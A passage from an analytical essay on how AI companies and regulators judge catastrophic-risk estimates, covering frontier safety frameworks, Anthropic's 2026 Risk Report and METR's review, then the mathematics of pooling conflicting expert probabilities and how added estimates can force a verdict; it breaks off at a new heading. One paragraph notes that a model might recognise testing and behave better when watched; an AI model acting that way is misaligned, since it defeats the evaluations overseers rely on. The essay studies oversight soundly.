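The companies' own policies contain the most detailed rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found that nine set capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company adds safeguards. It isn't a tolerance limit, since a model can have a dangerous ability while good safeguards keep the risk low.

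Companies also define these thresholds differently. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying it requires estimating the probability and size of the harm, and the framework gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead bases its threshold on abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

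Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It still tests its models' cyber abilities, but the policy doesn't require it to add safeguards, whatever the results. Choosing the categories is therefore a way to control the estimates. A critic who thinks an AI-assisted cyberattack is the most likely catastrophe has no threshold in Anthropic's policy on which to base her argument.

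Companies also handle approval internally. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves approval to its internal governance bodies.

Anthropic's procedure is the clearest example of how an estimate becomes a decision. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of the policy. They make "the ultimate determination regarding the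 adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only if a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Requiring this extra approval is sensible, because any company could use that argument to excuse almost any release.

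Anthropic's policy sets no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and no rule on whose estimates count. Anthropic refers instead to a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and acknowledges that people may have very different views of what makes a risk assessment good. It writes that third parties should ultimately decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, but for now its own executives decide.

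Suppose all six experts on the example panel comment on a draft. The CEO and RSO could be persuaded by the estimate of 0.05 and stop the release, or they could disagree with it and approve the release. Either decision would comply with the policy. Because no formula connects the estimates to the decision, no single estimate can determine the outcome, and a competitor can't block a release by planting a high one. But the executives also don't have to exclude a dissenter to get the verdict they want, since they can simply find her unconvincing.

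Staff have some protection if they object. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but that channel would not help someone who only disagrees with the estimate, because thinking the risk is ten times higher than the report concludes isn't a breach.

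Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic selects them after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. In April 2026, the trust gained this approval power and the power to request a review, according to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

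Timing weakens the reviewers' position. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment, so a review can easily begin after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews earlier. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

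| Rule or policy | Who produces the estimate | Who may challenge it | Who decides | Limit or admission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Company | Outside evaluators, AI Office, scientific panel | Company, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Company defines acceptable risk; panel members must be independent |
| California SB 53 | Company | Third parties that the company involves | Company, which must follow its published framework | Company chooses thresholds; the law defines severity |
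| White House accord | Company | Internal team, outside auditor | Company, with a board committee overseeing repairs | No definition of a qualified auditor |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Company specialists | Staff, invited outsiders, external reviewers | CEO and RSO; also board and trust if marginal risk is central | No limit on probability; criteria for external reviewers only |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company staff | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, though a board committee can reverse it | Capability thresholds |
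| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Company staff | Internal governance bodies | Internal governance bodies | Cyber threshold of "severe" expected harm, without a figure |

### How Anthropic reached its August 2026 judgment

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as they stood on July 15. Its most elaborate argument, about misalignment, consists of eight main claims, most of them graded in words. For example, the company considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

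Anthropic bases the second of those claims on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. On their own, two of these lead it to the grade "unlikely" and two only to "somewhat unlikely", but it gives the four together a stronger grade than any one of them.

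That can be reasonable if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If one shared flaw defeats all four, the probability is 0.2, which is 125 times higher. One such flaw might be that the model recognises when someone is testing it and behaves better as a result. Anthropic lists this among its limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes. Whoever judges how much the lines of evidence overlap has about as much influence on the result as someone choosing between experts.

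The report also describes the review process before a model's internal deployment and gives an overall assessment of the misalignment risk. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviews that assessment. A model can find errors in an argument, but it is hardly an independent critic when the argument is about its own trustworthiness.

Most of the grades were still reassuring. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threat categories had become more serious since the February report, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The grade for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, because Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The earlier estimate had relied on those filters, and an outsider without access to the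 company's systems would have had little chance of finding the gap.

The fourth category, automated research and development (R&D), covers models that greatly accelerate research, including research on AI itself. According to the commentary, Anthropic's judgment was again "low", but with less conviction. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. It had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

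### Who disagreed, and where the disagreement went

Anthropic had already heard objections to this part of its case from METR (2026). In May, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the February report, which it summarised as an argument that the risk was "very low". METR found significant problems with the analytical rigour and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The policy does not require Anthropic to change a conclusion or suspend a model after an adverse review.

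At Anthropic's invitation, METR then spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and computing credits. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. The reviewers agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

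This is the main dissent on the public record, and it appeared twelve weeks after the report. Readers also can't fully check it, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

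The policy is less open about internal dissent. Comments from staff go to the two executives and later to the board and the trust, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish them. Anthropic (2025) published a review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, alongside METR's, with its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, but it isn't required to do so again. If a report doesn't mention dissent, the public therefore can't infer that everyone inside the company agreed. Scripps News reports that there were disagreements within METR too, so even the outside review combined several views into one conclusion.

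### A threshold that depends on the estimate

The dispute about the threshold resembles the worked panel, because this threshold contains a number. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, and automation must plausibly be able to account for much of the increase.

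METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times the previous rate since October 2025, just below the threshold of two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes values on both sides of two, whether the threshold had been crossed depended partly on which number the company used. The index is also only one way to measure progress, and the policy includes further conditions about the baseline.

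Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic had warned in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

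Anthropic can also redefine the threshold. On July 8, a week before the date that the August report covers, it decided that it would no longer treat the threshold as crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. It argued that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress at a constant rate may continue without accelerating. That is a fair argument about what to measure, but the company being measured still rewrote the criterion shortly before applying it, with its own board's approval.

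On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic did not go as far as METR, which had suggested that the July models had met the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

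The distinction could affect who can challenge the next estimate. Under version 3.4, an external review is mandatory if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. The RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so the company itself would be the first to rule on that argument. The trust could still request a review, and Anthropic could invite one, as it did with METR. But if Anthropic underestimates its models, it can avoid the mandatory review that might have corrected the error.

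The same concentration of authority can produce caution. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. CEO Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could ordinarily also approve the next release without the consent of anyone outside the company.

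## Should expert estimates be pooled or kept as a set?

A regulator who publishes her rule in advance can't weigh conflicting estimates however she likes, as Anthropic's executives can. She has to say whether she will pool the estimates into one number or test the release against each of them, and which formula she will use if she pools them. For the expert panel in the worked example, the choice of formula alone can determine whether the company may release its model.

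### Three ways to pool

The linear pool is a weighted average. If expert i gives the estimate pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the pooled estimate is

w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean.

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. The odds of a catastrophe are p / (1 − p), so an estimate of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. The regulator averages the logarithms of the experts' odds and converts the result back into a probability:

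log [p / (1 − p)] = w₁ log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ log [pₙ / (1 − pₙ)].

With more than two outcomes, she takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets this as averaging the experts' evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on a log-odds scale.

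The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the two middle ones when their number is even.

| Method | Five estimates | With 0.05 added | Verdict with 0.05 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.00032 | 0.0086 | Reject |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.00015 | 0.0004 | Accept |
| Median | 0.0002 | 0.00035 | Accept |
| Maximum (worst-case rule) | 0.0008 | 0.05 | Reject |

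Pooling alone therefore doesn't remove the dissenting sixth expert's power over the decision. With linear pooling, that expert accounts for 97% of the combined estimate, and the regulator rejects just as she would under the worst-case rule. Even if the sixth expert's weight is reduced and the other five share the rest equally, the regulator still rejects whenever that weight is above about 1.4%. With logarithmic pooling, the weight would have to be above about 32% for her to reject.

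The two pools differ so much because the linear pool depends on absolute differences and the logarithmic pool mainly on ratios, so low estimates matter much more in the logarithmic pool. If the regulator dropped the estimate of 0.00001 from the panel of six, the logarithmic pool would double to 0.00084, while the linear pool would rise only from 0.0086 to 0.0103.

A simple argument for the linear pool is that if the regulator thinks each of the six estimates has a one-in-six chance of being the right one, her own probability of catastrophe should be their plain average, 0.0086. To reach 0.0004 by the same reasoning while treating the other five alike, she would have to give the sixth expert only about a 0.16% chance of being right. A defender of the logarithmic pool can reply that the estimates are six people's readings of the evidence, not rival theories of which exactly one is true. That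 reply is reasonable if the six have seen much the same evidence, but poor if the sixth expert knows something the others don't.

### What each formula preserves

Theorists compare pooling formulas by which axioms, or general requirements, they meet. Dietrich and List (2014) begin with two in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Unanimity preservation means that if all the experts hold the same probability distribution, the pool is that distribution. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only formulas that meet both.

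Eventwise independence prevents anyone from changing the regulator's result by changing the list of outcomes. Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 0.0019, nearly twice the limit. One attributes 0.0018 to misuse and 0.0001 to loss of control, and the other does the reverse. If the regulator applies the logarithmic pool to the total, she gets 0.0019 and rejects the risk. If a company persuades her to list the two kinds of catastrophe separately, the same formula gives about 0.00042 for each, or 0.00085 in total, and she accepts the risk even though both experts put it above the limit. With a linear pool, she gets 0.0019 either way.

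The median has the opposite fault of not always giving coherent probabilities, which follows from the theorem because the median satisfies eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. If a third expert gives 0.0001 to each kind of catastrophe, the median is 0.0001 for misuse and 0.0001 for loss of control, which add up to 0.0002. But the median of the three experts' totals is 0.0019, so the regulator could use a median to justify either verdict.

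Eventwise independence also has a drawback, because an expert's other answers can show how far to trust her. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) imagine someone asking two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. The professors give New Jersey probabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, so they look about equally credible on residence. But the second professor is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and a formula that uses only the residence estimates ignores this.

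Under another axiom, external Bayesianity, if all the experts learn the same thing, the regulator should get the same result whether they update their estimates before she pools them or she pools first and then updates. The logarithmic pool meets this axiom, but a linear pool generally doesn't unless one expert has all the weight.

On the worked panel, the order of averaging and updating can change the verdict. Suppose the model passes a new safety test, and everyone agrees that the chance of a pass is 0.88 if no catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if one is. If the regulator averages the six original estimates and then updates, she gets 0.00098 and accepts. If the experts update first and she then averages, she gets 0.00102 and rejects. Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls the timing of a disclosure could exploit this. Here, a company would get its release approved if it withheld the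 test result until the regulator had averaged the estimates.

It is less clear that a good formula should meet the axiom. Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes two forecasters of a disease outbreak. Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild. Someone who sees only the new forecasts might trust Alice and Bob equally, but anyone who saw the earlier ones would trust Bob more, because Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely.

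Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) make the same point in *Opinion Pooling* and cite a result by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. If the regulator multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the new evidence, then rescales the weights, a linear pool gives the same result whether the regulator averages the estimates before or after updating. In the safety-test example, the sixth expert had thought a pass slightly less likely than the others did, so her weight falls from 0.167 to 0.161. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then 0.00098, and the regulator accepts in either order. I think this is a better remedy than abandoning the linear pool, but it requires the experts' earlier estimates as well as their latest ones.

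The table compares the formulas with a set that lists the experts' distributions separately. "No" means the property fails in at least some cases, leaving aside pools that give one expert all the weight.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a distribution that all experts share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps agreement about a single event | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
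| Depends only on estimates of the event in question | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives coherent probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the same result if experts update before or after pooling | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps two events independent if all experts consider them independent | No | No | No | Yes |

### Why the experts disagree

Dietrich and List argue that the right formula depends on why the experts disagree, which the regulator can't learn from the axioms. If the experts share all their information and only interpret it differently, the logarithmic pool is a reasonable choice. If each has private evidence, the combined estimate may belong outside the range of the individual ones. Suppose several climate experts began with a low probability for some event, and each raised it to 90% because of evidence the others haven't seen. Someone who had all their evidence should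 be more than 90% confident.

For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling. The regulator multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, adjusts for their shared background information, and rescales the results. On the worked panel, the result depends heavily on this adjustment. Suppose all six experts started with a 0.0001 probability of catastrophe and then saw independent private evidence. The sixth expert's evidence raised her odds of catastrophe about 500-fold, and the other five experts' evidence, taken together, raises the odds another eightfold. The combined estimate is about 0.3. If they had all started at 0.001 instead, the first five would each have seen evidence against catastrophe, and the combined estimate would be about 0.000004.

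Both results lie outside the panel's range of 0.00001 to 0.05, so the experts' combined evidence could support a probability above even the highest admitted estimate. The example exaggerates the effect for AI, because researchers read many of the same papers and their evidence overlaps. But a company's employees may have seen test results that other panel members haven't.

A regulator who sees only the numbers can't tell which of these situations she is in. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an extreme example in which two experts each receive a signal that is uninformative by itself, so both report 0.5. Together the signals reveal the truth, but no formula can recover it from two reports of 0.5.

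A formula for pooling estimates can be judged by its regret, the extra squared error it makes compared with someone who has all the experts' evidence. If the regulator knows nothing about how the experts got their information, no formula guarantees a lower worst-case regret than ignoring them and always announcing 0.5. If she knows that one of two experts has all the other's information and more, but not which one, the best formula has a worst-case regret of about 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average. These worst-case results don't show that averaging usually fails, but they do suggest that a regulator gains more from asking what the experts know than from refining her formula.

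### The case for keeping the estimates apart

A regulator who can't find out why her experts disagree has a reason not to pool their estimates into one number. Levi, whose credal sets appeared in the first section, thought that such disagreement calls for suspending judgment. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that, on his view, no compromise between conflicting experts is uniquely rational, so all possible linear pools of their estimates remain permissible until further inquiry settles the matter. For the panel of six, these pools include every value from 0.00001 to 0.05. The regulator would therefore suspend judgment on whether the risk is above the limit, and the worst-case rule would then require her to reject.

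The philosopher Martin Peterson reached a similar position from the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should guard against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. In 2007 he proposed the ecumenical principle, which requires policymakers to consider every expert's view in a precautionary appraisal, not only the views of the most prominent or influential. He warned against combining the views into a probability because the result would look more precise than it is. Elkin (2021) illustrates the worry in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* with two equally reliable medical experts who give a treatment a 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of working. Their average of 0.6 hides how far apart they are and makes the evidence seem to favour the treatment, when the experts disagree about whether it does.

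Peterson stated his principle in terms of plain belief instead of probability. A policymaker must believe a claim if all the experts do, may believe it if some do, and must not believe it if none do. On the panel of six, five experts think the risk is below the limit and one thinks it is above, so the regulator may believe either and could justify whichever verdict she preferred. Elkin objects that the rule for permitted beliefs defeats Peterson's own principle, because it lets a policymaker side with the most influential experts and disregard everyone else.

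Elkin instead proposes adopting all the experts' probabilities as a set. In the medical example, the policymaker's state of belief is {0.3, 0.9}, which preserves the experts' disagreement without adding precision. A probabilistic rule can therefore still satisfy the ecumenical principle. Elkin assumes that the experts are considering the same possibilities, but published AI estimates often concern different ones. For example, one may be about extinction and another about a million deaths.

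Elkin's reply is convincing on how to represent the disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the highest estimate should determine the decision. A linear pool also takes account of every expert. The ecumenical principle gives the regulator a good reason to publish all six estimates and admit that they conflict. She needs a further argument, such as the Caution principle of Gilboa and colleagues, to justify the worst-case rule.

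Sets also do well on the axioms. Elkin and Pettigrew credit Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana with a systematic study of convex sets, which contain every mixture of the experts' distributions. Pooling into a convex set always keeps estimates within the experts' range and gives the same result whether the experts update before or after pooling. No formula that produces a single distribution can do both without giving one expert all the weight. Elkin and Gregory Wheeler have defended sets as a response to disagreement between equally competent people, since a set treats every opinion equally without making anyone abandon theirs. A list of the experts' distributions without the mixtures satisfies every axiom that Elkin and Pettigrew consider, but it does so by leaving the distributions uncombined.

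One of those axioms, No Regrets, shows both an advantage and a drawback of keeping a set. Suppose the panel can trade, as a group, a contract that pays $1 million if the catastrophe happens. With the linear pool, the group prices the contract at about $8,600. Five experts think it is worth $800 or less and would regret buying it, while the sixth thinks it is worth $50,000 and would regret selling it. With a set, the group buys only at $10 or less and sells only at $50,000 or more, so no member objects to any trade, but the group refuses every trade at prices in between. A regulator can't abstain like this, because the model will be either on the market or off it even if the regulator makes no decision about its release.

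### What a set leaves out

A set ignores how many experts gave each estimate, so it can lead to a different verdict from a pool. If forty experts instead of one give 0.0002, and the other five estimates stay the same, the linear pool falls from 0.0086 to 0.0013, still above the limit. With a hundred, it falls to 0.0007 and the regulator accepts. Under the worst-case rule, she rejects in every case. Rejecting would be right if the hundred experts had all relied on the same mistaken paper, but hard to defend if each had investigated the danger independently and found nothing.

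Keeping estimates as a set also counts a careless expert's estimate as much as a careful one's. Elkin and Pettigrew borrow an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a colleague called Harry denies that 2 + 2 = 4. If the group keeps all its members' probabilities as a set, Harry's near-zero probability counts as much as anyone else's. An expert with unsupported views could also deliberately submit an extreme estimate. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that they have no satisfactory way to discount such people within a set. But if someone may freely exclude experts altogether, they could exclude all but one.

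Kyburg and Pittarelli raise the separate objection that convex sets include mixtures of experts' distributions, which can have properties that every expert rejects. They describe a coin whose tosses are independent and whose chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.01 if that chance is 0.1, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. An equal mixture of these two distributions gives two heads a probability of 0.13. It also gives heads a 0.3 chance on each toss, so two heads would have a probability of only 0.09 if the tosses were independent. The mixture is coherent, but its tosses are not independent.

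Someone who bets according to the mixture can lose money steadily. She would buy a ticket for $13 that pays $100 if both tosses land heads, and sell a ticket for $25.50 that pays $150 if the first lands heads and the second tails. The mixture implies that both prices are fair. But if the chance of heads is strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, she loses money on average. At 0.3, she loses an average of $10 each time she makes both trades.

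Mixtures can also cause needless indecision. Levi's rule permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. In Kyburg and Pittarelli's example with three options, no expert thinks the second is best, but Levi's rule permits it once the regulator adds mixtures of the experts' distributions to the set.

These are good reasons to prefer a plain list of distributions. But they don't affect the worst-case rule when the regulator applies it to the total risk, because mixtures leave the highest estimate unchanged. They matter when she uses the distributions for something more complicated, such as working out how several steps combine.

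### Between a pool and a set

Some rules let the regulator weigh experts by credibility without committing to exact weights. In Yang's model, a decision-maker who dislikes uncertainty has a set of possible weightings and judges each option by the weighting under which it does worst. This method is a linear pool if the set contains only one weighting, and the worst-case rule if it contains every possible weighting, including those that give one expert all the weight.

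Suppose the regulator allows the sixth expert a weight of 0 to 1% and splits the rest equally among the other five. The highest pooled estimate is then 0.0008, so she accepts. If she allows up to 5%, the highest is 0.0028, so she rejects. Yang's most general rule uses several sets of weightings. An optimistic "self" picks the set, and a pessimistic one then picks the worst weighting within it. If the regulator considered both the 1% and the 5% set, the optimistic self would pick the 1% set, and the regulator would accept.

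Such rules solve the problem of Harry by allowing his weight to be close to zero. But they transfer the admitting body's power to whoever sets the weights. On this panel, an official who wants the release can admit the sixth expert, publish her estimate and still get the release accepted by capping her weight at 1%. A 2% cap would change the verdict, but few outsiders would notice the difference. The official would need a defensible basis for the weights, such as tests of how well each expert's past probabilities matched events.

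When nobody has a track record, the regulator could calculate weights from the estimates themselves. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) describes a method that gives each expert's opinion less weight the further it lies from a colleague's, and repeats the calculation until everyone agrees. In the paper's example, three experts give 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.383, but the method gives 0.3175 because the expert at 0.9 has less influence. With the same settings, it would roughly halve the linear pool's estimate for the panel of six, but the result would still be several times the limit.

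Weighting experts by how closely they agree with the majority requires no outside judgment about who is credible, which removes one opportunity for bias. But it treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. If one expert disagrees because she has found a real danger the others missed, a regulator using this method will give her estimate too little weight.

### Combining totals or parts

The regulator must also decide which numbers to combine. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to help design a pathogen and someone gets past the company's safeguards. Two experts consider these conditions independent. One expects a capable model with strong safeguards, so she estimates their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.005. The other expects a less capable model with weak safeguards, so he estimates them at 0.005 and 0.1. Each expert multiplies the two probabilities and gets 0.0005, which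 is half the limit.

| Method | Combining the two totals | Combining each factor, then multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0005 | 0.00053 |
| Maximum | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.0005 | 0.000025 |

If the regulator takes the highest value of each factor, she gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is ten times the limit and twenty times either expert's own estimate. She would also reject if she averaged each factor. Combining the two experts' factors produces a range in which the highest value is 400 times the lowest, even though the experts agree completely about the risk and nobody has added or excluded an estimate.

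Averaging the experts' whole distributions instead of each factor separately keeps the total at 0.0005 but leads to the problem that Kyburg and Pittarelli describe. The average for each factor is 0.0525, and two independent factors of that size would give a total of 0.0028. The pooled distribution therefore implies that a capable model and failed safeguards occur together less often than they would if they were independent, which neither expert said.

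Combining estimates factor by factor can still be reasonable when experts specialise. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, propose a "premise-based" approach that first combines the probabilities of basic events, then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. If the first expert is a biologist and the second works on safeguards, the regulator might trust each on their own subject. She would then take 0.1 for both factors and conclude that the risk is 0.01, which would surprise both experts. If their specialities were reversed, she would take 0.005 for both and get 0.000025.

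The regulator needs to know who is competent to judge each factor before she combines different experts' answers. If she doesn't know, it is safer to combine their totals, since each total at least reflects one person's consistent view of how the catastrophe would happen. She should also decide whether to combine factors or totals before she sees the estimates. Otherwise, people can push for whichever method gives the result they want, such as taking the highest value of each factor to get a rejection or using the totals to get an acceptance.

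## How can added estimates force a verdict?

Someone who wants a particular verdict from a panel can persuade a member to report a number he doesn't believe, or bring in a new expert who sincerely believes a number that would produce that verdict. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' views, have proved a good deal about misreporting, but much of it offers no protection against new experts. Under the worst-case rule, for example, an expert who only wants the panel to share her view has no reason to misreport, yet adding one estimate of 0.05 would reverse the verdict of the panel in the worked example.

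### Misreporting by a panel member

Dietrich and List (2026) define manipulation in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. An expert can manipulate a result if it differs from her sincere estimate and she could move it towards that estimate by reporting a different one while everyone else's report stays the same.

When a panel averages its estimates, almost any expert can move the average to her own estimate by misreporting it. On the panel of six, the sixth expert's true estimate is 0.05, but the average is only 0.0086 when she reports it. If she reports 0.29839 instead, the average becomes 0.05.

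She has no such opportunity under the maximum, because the result is already her own estimate. The other five think the result is too high, but they can't lower it, because the 0.05 isn't their estimate. The same reasoning applies to every quantile rule, which lists the estimates in ascending order and takes the one at a fixed position, such as the middle for the median or the top for the maximum. An expert whose estimate is below the result can change it only by reporting a number above it, which can only move the result further from what she believes.

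For the median, this guarantee requires an odd number of experts, or a fixed rule for which of the two middle estimates to use. If the regulator averages the two, as she did for the panel of six, the expert whose estimate is 0.0005 can raise the median from 0.00035 to 0.00045 by reporting 0.0007.

Dietrich and List trace the difference between averages and quantiles to a property they call reinforcement monotonicity, which requires that the panel's result stay the same if an expert adopts it as her own estimate. Suppose half of a panel says 10 and the other half says 20, so the average is 15. If an expert moves from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15. When an expert adopts the panel's median or maximum, that result always stays the same.

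By this standard, the worst-case rule is harder to manipulate than an average. But the standard applies only to experts who want the result to be close to their sincere estimate. A panel member who secretly works for a competitor and whose sincere estimate is 0.0002 can report 0.05 and force a rejection.

An expert may have reason to exaggerate her estimate even if she has no financial stake in the decision. Suppose the expert whose estimate is 0.0008 thinks the regulator's limit of 0.001 should be 0.0005. She considers the release unacceptable, and she can block it by reporting any number above 0.001. The record would then show a disagreement about how large the risk is, although she actually disagrees with the regulator about how much risk society should accept.

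### How many new estimates does it take?

Now suppose that every expert is honest. The competitor looks for a qualified researcher who puts the risk at 0.05 and proposes her for the panel. The search might not take long, since about half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10% or more on a similar question, although that question covered a broader outcome and usually set no deadline. The worst-case rule resists misreporting, but that doesn't help when the added estimate is sincere.

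Other rules require more new estimates. The table shows how many new estimates of 0.05 it takes to turn acceptance into rejection, first for the original panel of five experts and then for a panel of 500, in which 100 experts give each of the five original estimates. The last two columns also use the panel of five.

| Rule | Entries of 0.05, panel of 5 | Entries of 0.05, panel of 500 | Single entry that is enough alone | Added zeros that then restore acceptance |
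|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | Above 0.001 | No number is enough |
| Linear pool | 1 | 7 | Above about 0.0044 | 46 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3 | 239 | Above about 0.93 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 500 | None | 1 |

The logarithmic pool rises to 0.0004 with one added estimate, 0.0008 with two and 0.0014 with three. The median rises more slowly and is still 0.0008 after four. A fifth brings the panel to ten members, so the median becomes the average of the middle two estimates, 0.0008 and 0.05, which is 0.0254. If the regulator took the lower of those two instead, the competitor would need to add a sixth estimate.

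For the linear pool, the count follows from a short formula. If n experts have an average estimate of m, and k entrants each report x, the new average exceeds the limit t when

k > n(t − m) / (x − t).

The same formula works for the logarithmic pool if every probability is replaced by its log-odds. In both cases, the required number of entrants grows in proportion to the size of the panel. Entrants must make up about 1.4% of the enlarged panel for the linear pool and 32% for the logarithmic pool, which are the weights the sixth expert needed in the previous section. For the median, they must make up half. Under the maximum, a larger panel gives no protection against added estimates.

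The number of added estimates needed also depends on how extreme they are. Under the logarithmic pool, two estimates just over 0.1 could replace the three at 0.05, but the competitor would have to find people who believe the higher number or are willing to pretend to. Under the median, adding a single estimate cannot push the result across the limit, even if that estimate is 1.

### Adding low estimates

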